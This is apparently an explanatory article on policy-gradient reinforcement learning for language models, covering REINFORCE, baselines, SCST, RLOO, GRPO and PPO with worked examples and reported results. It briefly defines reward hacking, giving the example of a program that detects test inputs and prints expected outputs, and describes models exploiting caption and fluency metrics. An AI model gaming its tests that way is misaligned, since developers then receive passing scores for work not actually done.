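# Reinforcement learning for language models with continuous and binary rewards

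## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number, called the reward, that rates them, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that rated well. With a language model, the action is a piece of text. The reward might come from a program that checks an answer against a key, a classifier that measures style, or a second network fitted to human preferences. Developers apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. They mostly use policy-gradient methods, which nudge the model's parameters so that high-reward text becomes more probable. The best known are REINFORCE, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). According to Lambert's open textbook *Reinforcement Learning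 from Human Feedback*, these methods differ mainly in how they estimate whether a response was better than average and how they restrain each update.

Reinforcement learning used to take little compute compared with pretraining. According to the introduction to the RLHF Book, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base model. It also reports that reinforcement learning's share has been growing since.

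### Predicting given text and scoring the model's own

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. Always picking the most probable token is greedy decoding; drawing at random according to the probabilities is sampling. Either way, the probability of a whole response $y$ is a product over its tokens,

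$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of some given text $y^*$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Every term conditions on the given text and not on anything the model wrote. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out two ways in which this differs from how people use the model. First, the model only continues correct text in training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, so early errors can lead to later ones. They called this *exposure bias*. Second, people judge the result by a score on the whole text. For translation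 this was usually BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. BLEU is not differentiable, because swapping a word either makes the score jump or leaves it unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. A test that a program either passes or fails has the same problem.

Mixing the model's own words into its training input is an obvious remedy for exposure bias, but keeping the reference text as the target can then teach the model the wrong next word. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the target for the next word is "walk" again. Once the model has departed from the reference, the reference no longer provides the right continuation, and a score for the finished text becomes more useful.

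The harm exposure bias does to modern models is less settled than the standard account suggests. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.99, the chance of generating a text without an error would fall below one half by the 69th step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes that this calculation applies to transformers, the network design behind current language models. Transformers attend back over their own output, so their errors are not independent, and some evidence suggests that error rates fall partway through a text.

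In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured something close to exposure bias directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned an integer to each word and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong sums. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes the problem, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. That remains a hypothesis, and because thinking models differ from the others both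 in training and in how much they write, the result does not show that reinforcement learning fixes the problem.

The mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation score is the stronger reason to use reinforcement learning. A correct proof or a polite refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, but cross-entropy treats only the wording in the training data as correct.

### Policy, rollout and reward

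When reinforcement learning is applied to text generation, the *policy* is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, and the *reward* $r(x, y)$ is the number assigned to it. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the token-level version, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Usually the reward arrives only after the last token, so many implementations treat the whole response as a single action.

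A *continuous reward* is a score on a numerical scale. One example is a style classifier's probability, say 0.83, that a reply is formal. Another is the output of a reward model, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices between responses to give any text a single score. A *binary reward* is 0 or 1 for the whole response. An exact-match reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem equals the reference answer, and a unit-test reward is 1 if a generated program passes every test. With a binary reward, the expected reward on a prompt is the *success rate* $p$, the probability that a rollout receives a reward of 1.

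Each of these rewards is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a program might pass its unit tests by detecting the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which for one prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

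The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. The way round this starts from the chain rule for logarithms, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over rollouts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
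&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

To estimate the gradient of the expected reward, one samples a rollout, computes the gradient of its log-probability and multiplies it by the reward. This requires only the reward's value, not its derivative, so the reward can come from a BLEU score, a classifier or a test suite. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this method, called REINFORCE, for small networks of random units, including the case where one reward arrives after many steps.

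The formula assumes that the rollouts are sampled from the current policy (*on-policy sampling*). After an update, the old rollouts come from a slightly different distribution than the updated policy's.

Williams also allowed for a *baseline* $b$, a reference value that one subtracts from the reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response that happened to come up. Under that condition it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

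$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] &= b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all of them up by the same amount has no effect. The baseline therefore adds no *bias*, which is the gap between an estimate's average and the true value. It does affect the *variance*, which is how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. A high-variance gradient points in a rather different direction each time, so training needs more rollouts or smaller steps.

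The difference $r - b$ is the *advantage*, how much better a response did than the baseline. (Textbooks reserve the word for the case where $b$ is the true expected reward, and treat other values as estimates.) Ranzato and colleagues showed that, at the network's output layer, the REINFORCE gradient for each token is the cross-entropy gradient with the sampled token as the target, multiplied by the advantage. REINFORCE therefore amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own text, with a weight that can be negative. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* notes that if human translations are used instead, each with the top score of 1, the objective reduces to ordinary likelihood training.

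REINFORCE trains on the model's own samples, so it can only strengthen what the policy already sometimes produces. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences, and a policy with random parameters will essentially never write a good one. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from random parameters. Their method, MIXER, began with cross-entropy training, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it step by step to earlier words. Compared with cross-entropy training alone, MIXER raised the BLEU score for translation from 17.74 to 20.73. For headline writing, it raised ROUGE, a similar overlap measure for summaries, from 13.01 to 16.22.

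The gains were specific to the metric used in training. On the headline task, the cross-entropy model had a BLEU score of 8.16, and training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a similar result from 2016, when a translation team gained BLEU points through reinforcement learning but human raters saw no improvement.

### Four responses, worked through

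Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the policy can give only four responses. One reward is binary and measures correctness, and the other is continuous and equals a classifier's probability that the response is formal (the numbers are invented). The baseline for each reward is the policy's expected reward, which is 0.40 for correctness and 0.73 for formality.

| Response | Probability | Correct? | Advantage | Formality | Advantage |
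|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It's 54." | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| B: "That is 56." | 0.30 | 1 | +0.60 | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| C: "54, I think." | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| D: "The product is 56." | 0.10 | 1 | +0.60 | 0.90 | +0.17 |

Let the policy have one adjustable number per response, a logit, and let the softmax function turn the four logits into probabilities. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, derives the REINFORCE update for this kind of policy. If the policy samples response $y$, the logit of each response $a$ changes by

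$$\alpha\,(r - b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a = y] - \pi(a)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathbf{1}[a = y]$ is 1 for the sampled response and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 1$, single samples give these changes:

| Reward and sample | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, B sampled | none | −0.40 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Binary, B sampled | 0.40 | −0.24 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
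| Binary, A sampled | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary, A sampled | 0.40 | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Continuous, C sampled | none | −0.24 | −0.18 | +0.48 | −0.06 |
| Continuous, C sampled | 0.73 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

With the binary reward and no baseline, a wrong answer produces no update because its reward is 0. Williams noted that this case matches an older scheme called "reward-inaction". With the baseline, sampling a wrong answer lowers its probability and raises the probabilities of the others, while the update for a correct answer shrinks. Individual updates are still crude, because sampling B lowers the probability of D, which is equally correct, and sampling A raises that of C, which is equally wrong. Only the average update over many samples moves every answer in the right direction, by −0.16, +0.18, −0.08 and +0.06 for A to D, with or without the baseline.

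Subtracting a baseline is more useful with the continuous reward because every score is positive. Without a baseline, the policy moves towards whatever response it samples. For example, sampling C, the least formal of the four responses, raises its logit by 0.48. With the baseline, sampling C lowers its logit by a much smaller amount.

For the binary reward, the baseline cuts the variance, summed over the four logits, from 0.252 to 0.108, or by a little over half. For the continuous reward, it cuts the variance from 0.385 to 0.006, a factor of about 65. The continuous reward benefits more because most of each formality score is a constant that all four responses share, and that constant contributes only noise. A 0-or-1 reward keeps a wide spread whatever one subtracts, and Lambert gives this as the reason such rewards produce noisier gradients. A simulation in the McGill slides shows the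 same effect of a baseline. With ten options whose rewards average about +4, a learner with a baseline finds the best option far more reliably than one without.

The baseline that minimizes variance differs slightly from the expected reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) explains that it also depends on the size of each response's gradient. In the binary example, the optimal baseline is 0.46 and the expected reward is 0.40, but using the optimal baseline would reduce the variance only from 0.108 to 0.106.

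Baselines may do more than reduce variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the baseline determines whether natural policy gradient, a more aggressive relative of REINFORCE, works, even though the variance is unbounded with or without it. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, sampling an action always makes it more likely to be sampled again, so the policy can lock onto a bad action permanently. Subtracting the expected reward prevents this. The theorem does not directly apply to language models, which are not trained with this algorithm, but the +0.48 for response C is an example of the same mechanism on a small scale.

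### The choices a method has to make

The example's baselines could be calculated directly because it listed every response with its probability and reward. In practice, a method has to estimate the baseline from the reward of the model's own greedy response, the average reward of several rollouts or a learned prediction. It also needs an update rule, which can be one plain REINFORCE step per batch of rollouts or several steps on the same batch with clipping to limit the change. It may train a critic, a network that predicts the expected reward from a partly written response, so that different tokens in one response can receive different advantages. The rollouts need to vary, because if the policy always writes the same response, there are no others to compare it with. Most methods also add a regulariser to keep the policy's text sensible, such as a cross-entropy loss on given examples or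 a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

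## Self-critical training and other baselines from the model's own samples

One way to estimate the expected reward for a prompt with little extra compute is to have the model answer the prompt again and score that answer too. The model can give its greedy response or draw one or more further samples, and neither option requires training a second network. The greedy version became popular first, in image captioning, where a network writes a one-sentence description of a picture.

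### The greedy response as baseline

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced the method, known as SCST. For each prompt (in their case an image), one training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a response $y$ from the policy.
2. Decode a second response $\hat{y}$ greedily.
3. Score both responses with the same reward function.
4. Weight the log-probability gradient of every token in $y$ by the difference between the two scores.

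The gradient estimate is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\hat{y})\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training makes a sample more probable if it scores higher than the greedy response and less probable if it scores lower. The greedy response receives no gradient. It depends on the prompt and the current parameters but not on the sampled $y$, so using its score as a baseline adds no bias. The baseline requires one more generation per prompt. Rennie and colleagues chose greedy decoding because their captioner also used it at test time, so a sample has to score higher than the caption the system would have produced.

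In the "7 × 8" example, the greedy response is A, "It's 54.", with a formality score of 0.70. Subtracting this score cuts the variance from 0.385 to 0.007, compared with 0.006 when subtracting the expected score of 0.73. For correctness, A scores 0, so subtracting its score leaves the variance at 0.252.

### Results on image captions

Rennie and colleagues trained on 113,287 images from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, and tested on another 5,000. The reward was CIDEr, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with the human captions, giving more weight to rarer sequences. Every model began with cross-entropy training. The comparison included MIXER, the earlier method of Ranzato and colleagues, with and without its learned baseline.

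| Training | CIDEr on the test images |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 |
| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 |
| MIXER with a learned baseline | 104.9 |
| SCST | 106.3 |

Training on CIDEr without any baseline produced 11 of the 15.4 points of improvement. The greedy baseline's lead over the learned one was small. With a stronger captioning model and four random seeds, plain REINFORCE averaged 110.4, a learned baseline 113.2 and SCST 113.8, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5. SCST did at least as well as the learned baseline with nothing extra to train, which makes it attractive in practice.

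At first the CIDEr calculation did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, and training favored fragments such as "with a" and "and a", even though the version of CIDEr in use had safeguards against gaming. Counting the marker as a word fixed this by lowering the reward for unfinished sentences. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics that the researchers tracked, but training on METEOR, another caption metric, lowered CIDEr to 80.5, well below the cross-entropy model's score.

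SCST gives every token in a caption the same weight, although some words raise the score and others lower it. Rennie and colleagues tried three refinements. In *time-dependent SCST*, the baseline for the word at position $t$ is the reward of a caption that keeps the sampled words before $t$ and finishes greedily. "True" SCST uses the same baseline but replaces the reward with the score of a caption that keeps the sampled words up to a little beyond $t$ and then finishes greedily. The third refinement was a learned correction to the greedy baseline. None of the three gave a significant gain over SCST on MSCOCO.

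Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, got better results with nearly the same idea. They completed the caption greedily from just before and just after each word, and credited the word with the difference in reward. This is equivalent to "True" SCST with no lookahead beyond the current word. Their model reached a CIDEr of 115.1, against 112.7 for their own rerun of SCST and 113.9 for a method with a learned estimator. Averaging five random completions instead of using the greedy one gave 115.4. They report single models and no repeated seeds, so some of the disagreement with Rennie and colleagues may be noise. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a completion from every position. This is manageable for captions of at most 16 words, but much less so for a response of several thousand tokens.

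### The greedy baseline under a binary reward

How good a baseline is depends on how far it lies from the expected reward. Write $\mu$ for the expected reward on a prompt and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the reward. For any baseline $b$ that is independent of the sampled response, the mean squared weight on the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(b-\mu)^2\big].$$

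The gradient's variance also depends on the size of each response's log-probability gradient, but the mean squared weight is a reasonable guide to it. With the greedy baseline, the second term is the squared gap between the greedy response's reward and the samples' average reward. Rennie and colleagues found that SCST generally had lower gradient variance than the learned baseline, but much higher variance in the first epoch. The gap explains this early variance, because most sampled captions still scored far below the greedy ones.

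With a binary reward, the greedy baseline is either 0 or 1, and the expected reward is the success rate $p$. If the greedy response is correct, a correct sample has a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$ and a wrong one has a weight of $-1$, so only failures produce updates. If the greedy response is wrong, a correct sample has a weight of $+1$ and a wrong one has a weight of 0, so only successes produce updates, as in REINFORCE with no baseline. The mean squared weight is $1-p$ in the first case and $p$ in the second. A baseline equal to the success rate would give $p(1-p)$, which is smaller than both.

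| Success rate $p$ | Greedy response correct ($1-p$) | Greedy response wrong ($p$) | Baseline equal to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

When the greedy response is typical of the samples, the greedy baseline is close to ideal. At a success rate of 0.9 with a correct greedy response, the mean squared weight is 0.10, against an ideal of 0.09. At a success rate of 0.5, it is twice the ideal whether or not the greedy response is correct. The baseline does badly when the greedy response is unrepresentative. If the policy succeeds only 10% of the time but the greedy response is correct, the mean squared weight is 0.90, ten times the ideal and nine times the value with no baseline. This can easily happen with long responses, because any single response, including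 the greedy one, has a tiny probability and is weak evidence of the success rate.

Many samples also produce no update. When the success rate is 0.9 and the greedy response is correct, nine samples in ten have zero weight. The update is still correct on average, because the tenth sample has full weight and provides the whole signal.

### Averaging several samples

The obvious alternative is to sample several responses and average their rewards. The idea was already around when SCST was popular: *BanditSum* (2018), on summarising documents by picking sentences from them, listed both the average over samples and the greedy output as possible baselines. One precaution is necessary. If a response's own reward enters its baseline, the baseline is no longer independent of the response. The *leave-one-out* baseline avoids this by giving each of $K$ samples the mean reward of the other $K-1$:

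$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(x, y_j).$$

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, took this baseline from a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende and tested it against the greedy one. Both methods sampled five captions per image, so the baseline was the only thing that changed. The CIDEr scores were:

| Captioning model | Greedy baseline | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
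| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |
| UpDown, longer training, mean of five seeds | 127.3 | 127.9 |

The last row is the most reliable. The gap is only 0.6 points, but leave-one-out scored higher on all five seeds, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Luo also measured the gradient's variance across batches at the end of each epoch, and it was always lower with leave-one-out. Training was also slightly faster, because leave-one-out doesn't generate a greedy caption.

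The number of samples matters. The mean of $K-1$ independent rewards has a variance of $\sigma^2/(K-1)$, so the mean squared weight with leave-one-out is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\sigma^2.$$

That is twice the ideal for two samples, 1.25 times for five and 1.14 times for eight. For a binary reward, a correct greedy response gives $1/p$ times the ideal, so it is better than a two-sample average when $p$ is above 0.5 and better than a five-sample average only when $p$ is above 0.8. Luo's experiments are consistent with this pattern. Replacing the greedy caption with a single random one lowered CIDEr from 122.7 to 122.1. Luo attributed the drop to one sample being a noisy estimate of the average, whereas the greedy caption's score is biased but more stable.

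Researchers later applied both baselines to large language models, where the reward usually came from a reward model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the greedy baseline in *ReMax*. Their training loop takes six lines of code: sample a response, decode another greedily, subtract the greedy response's reward from the sample's, compute the sample's log-probability, multiply it by that difference, and update the model. This is SCST's update with a different reward. They presented it as a way to do without PPO's critic. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, the critic and its training data structures, including activations, gradients and optimizer states, took up 46% of GPU memory.

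Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, preferred leave-one-out, under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. They credit the estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019). It averages the gradient over the group:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[r(x,y_k) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

This is the formula that Luo used for captions, except that the reward in Ahmadian and colleagues' setup includes a KL penalty. They knew of ReMax and chose RLOO for its efficiency. A greedy response takes as much computation to generate as a sample, but SCST and ReMax discard it after scoring it. In RLOO, every response both trains the policy and helps set the baseline for the others. They also considered using the running average of all rewards seen so far in training as the baseline, which needs only one sample per prompt. But that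 average doesn't adjust for how hard each prompt is, and they found it much less effective. RLOO has since become common enough that *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the names RLOO and REINFORCE interchangeably.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt. Its advantage is

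$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The mean here includes the rollout's own reward, which looks like a violation of the independence rule but is harmless. A little algebra shows that

$$r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, 0.8 for a group of five, and a slightly larger learning rate would undo it. The real departure from RLOO is the division by the standard deviation, which puts every group's rewards on the same scale. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves that division out, so its advantages are RLOO's up to a constant. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) applied both variants and noted that its theoretical analysis needs fewer assumptions for Dr. GRPO.

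GRPO also borrows from PPO. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

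The ratio $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that sampled it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

To see how the baselines differ, suppose a group for "What is 7 × 8?" contains each of the four example responses once, with A as the greedy response. Correctness scores them 0, 1, 0 and 1, and formality scores them 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90. The weights on A, B, C and D are:

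| Method | Correctness | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline (SCST) | 0, +1, 0, +1 | 0, +0.10, −0.10, +0.20 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | −0.67, +0.67, −0.67, +0.67 | −0.07, +0.07, −0.20, +0.20 |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | −0.50, +0.50, −0.50, +0.50 | −0.05, +0.05, −0.15, +0.15 |
| Group mean and division (GRPO) | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −0.45, +0.45, −1.34, +1.34 |

Group baselines can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If every rollout in a group has the same reward, each reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. For a binary reward with success rate $p$ and group size $G$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 0.9, that is 66% of the time for groups of four and 19% for groups of sixteen. *SCOPD* (2026) ran into this when training a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, using GRPO with groups of four. The model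 already answered over half of the prompts correctly all four times, and only about a third of the groups had mixed outcomes. After 2,500 steps, or about 30 hours, accuracy was unchanged, and the model had improved only at following the required answer format. Larger groups or harder prompts would have given more mixed groups, but each step would have taken more compute.

### Keep it Simple: a style reward

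Ties are a problem for continuous rewards too, as a project on rewriting news articles in plainer English found. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, wanted to train a simplifier without examples of simplified text, which are scarce. They started from GPT-2 medium, an early language model from OpenAI, and gave it paragraphs from a corpus of 7 million news articles. Everything it learned about simplification came from the reward, which combined several scores between 0 and 1:

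- *Simplicity* multiplied a score for sentence structure by one for vocabulary. The first compared the drop in reading grade level with a target that was larger for harder paragraphs. The second checked that the new words were more common than the ones they replaced.
- *Fluency* combined a language model's probability for the text with the verdict of a classifier that learned, during training, to tell the simplifier's output from real paragraphs. The researchers added the classifier because the simplifier could learn to exploit a fixed language model, for example by changing capitalisation.
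- *Salience* measured how well another model could fill in blanks in the original paragraph after reading the simplified one.
- Two *guardrails* scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One required the output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times the length of the original. The other failed any output that named a person, place or other entity missing from the original.

The total reward was the product of all these scores, because in a sum a very high simplicity score could have made up for nonsense. Any one score near zero pulled the product down. The guardrails acted as a binary gate on this continuous reward, since failing a single one set it to exactly zero.

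With ordinary SCST, the sampled and greedy outputs could have nearly equal rewards in about 30% of training samples. The weight on the update was then close to zero, so the computation was largely wasted. The guardrails may have contributed, since two outputs that both fail a guardrail get a reward of zero, however much they differ otherwise.

The remedy, *k-SCST*, drops the greedy output, samples $k$ candidates and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Up to a constant factor, it is the same baseline as Luo's. Laban and colleagues compared SCST with k-SCST at $k$ = 4, 6 and 8, using six training runs for each. Rewards rose and varied less as $k$ increased, and they chose 8 because it was the most that fit in GPU memory. With six runs per setting, the comparison was more careful than most in this area, but it does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because k-SCST trains on $k$ sampled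 outputs per paragraph and SCST on one. Some of the gain could have come from the extra samples.

The finished simplifier scored 0.709 on SARI, which compares a simplification with both the original and a human reference. The next best system, also trained without examples, scored 0.677. All of the simplifier's test outputs had a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade level than the originals, but that formula was part of the reward. By Lexile, a readability measure not used in training, 72% were easier than the originals, compared with 79% of simplifications by professional editors. The gap between 100% and 72% gives some idea of how much of the improvement was specific to Flesch-Kincaid.

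The researchers also tested the texts on people, which is rarer. A simpler text should generally be quicker to understand, so they asked crowdworkers to read short news stories and answer comprehension questions, resubmitting until every answer was right. Readers needed 174 seconds on average with the original text and 143 with the model's version, or 18% less time. Part of the difference was due to length, as the model's versions were 13% shorter. After adjusting for length, readers were 1.06 times as fast as expected with the model's texts and 1.15 times as fast with the editors'.

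In an ablation without the fluency score, the model strung together fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Yet this version had a SARI score of 0.718, higher than the full model's, and 95% of its outputs were easier by Lexile. SARI and Lexile therefore failed to detect the broken text, even though the reward included neither metric.

### SCST against GRPO on captions

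In 2025, Liang compared SCST and GRPO on MSCOCO captions, with CIDEr as the reward. Cross-entropy training alone gave a CIDEr score of 84.3. Adding SCST raised it to 97.6, and adding GRPO instead raised it to 100.0. On Flickr8k, which has only 8,000 images, the corresponding scores were 34.2, 36.6 and 38.3. SCST also slightly lowered two of the other metrics on Flickr8k, while GRPO raised all of them. Liang reports that SCST's validation scores occasionally collapsed during training.

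The 2.4-point gap can't be attributed to the baseline alone, because the two setups differed in other ways. GRPO trained on five sampled captions per image at each step and SCST on one. GRPO also had a KL penalty, clipping and division by the standard deviation, which SCST lacked. Any of these could explain the steadier training. GRPO also didn't learn from fewer samples, although Liang counts it in GRPO's favour that it ran for only 5 epochs against SCST's 20. Five epochs with five samples make 25 sampled captions per image, compared with 20 for SCST (plus 20 greedy ones). GRPO's setup also had an "update step" of 20. If that means 20 updates on each batch, GRPO made far more updates in total than SCST.

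Luo's experiment is better evidence on the baseline itself, because it held the number of samples fixed and added no KL penalty. Its gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.0 points, so the group baseline might account for all of Liang's 2.4-point gap or only a small part of it.

### SCST in recent use

Researchers still use SCST, mostly for captioning. *Pretrained Image-Text Models are Secretly Video Captioners* (2025) applied it to video captioners built on 3- and 7-billion-parameter language models, and both had higher validation CIDEr with it than without. *HIMEC* (2026), which describes changes between satellite or aerial images, uses SCST as a second stage after cross-entropy training.

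The choice is more surprising in code completion. In *CoRoVA*, Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2026) wanted a code model to use other files in a project without reading them in full, because long prompts slow down suggestions in an editor. They compressed ten retrieved snippets into ten vectors and trained only the projector, a small network that converts those vectors into a form the code model can use. The reward was the sum of exact match, which is binary, and edit similarity, which is continuous and gives partial credit for a nearly correct line. They decided against PPO because it needs a critic, and against GRPO because it computes gradients for several rollouts per prompt.

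The reinforcement learning term was a small part of the training loss, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for cross-entropy. A third term, also with a weight of 0.1, kept the vectors for different snippets distinct. On about 4,300 test completions, the results were:

| Training of the projector | Exact match (%) | Edit similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code, no projector | 45.97 | 66.57 |
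| Cross-entropy and the distinctness term | 42.30 | 64.43 |
| Reinforcement learning term only | 40.61 | 63.91 |
| All three terms | 47.66 | 68.74 |

Adding the reinforcement learning term raised exact match by 5.4 points and edit similarity by 4.3. Without it, the code model did worse with the compressed snippets than with no retrieved code. The cross-entropy training loss rose from 0.89 to 1.02 even though the scores that developers care about improved.

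This is doubtful evidence for SCST. Cherniuk and colleagues describe the method as SCST, but the loss they give subtracts no baseline, and they compute the reward on a greedily decoded output. They partly attribute the poor result of using the reinforcement learning term alone to the lack of a baseline. If the greedy output were both the sample and the baseline, the two rewards would always cancel and there would be no update. As written, the loss raises the probability of the model's greedy completion in proportion to its score. This is closer to cross-entropy training on the model's better outputs than to REINFORCE, whose gradient is correct on average only with random samples. The gain suggests that including exact match and edit similarity in the loss helped, but the gain cannot be credited to the greedy baseline.

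## How PPO updates a language model

In their plain form, SCST and RLOO take one gradient step on a batch of rollouts, then discard it. This is wasteful because generating long responses is often the slowest part of training. But after the first step, the rollouts no longer come from the current policy, so the REINFORCE formula is no longer correct for them. PPO takes several steps on the same batch and limits how much the training objective can improve as the policy moves away from the one that generated the rollouts. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI was using it on language models by 2019.

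### The ratio and the clip

PPO usually treats each token as a separate action. During generation, the software records the probability of every token it samples. At each later update it computes the token's probability again and takes the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the current batch. It changes with every batch, while the reference model stays fixed. Multiplying a token's advantage by $\rho_t$ corrects for the current policy being more or less likely than the old one to generate that token.

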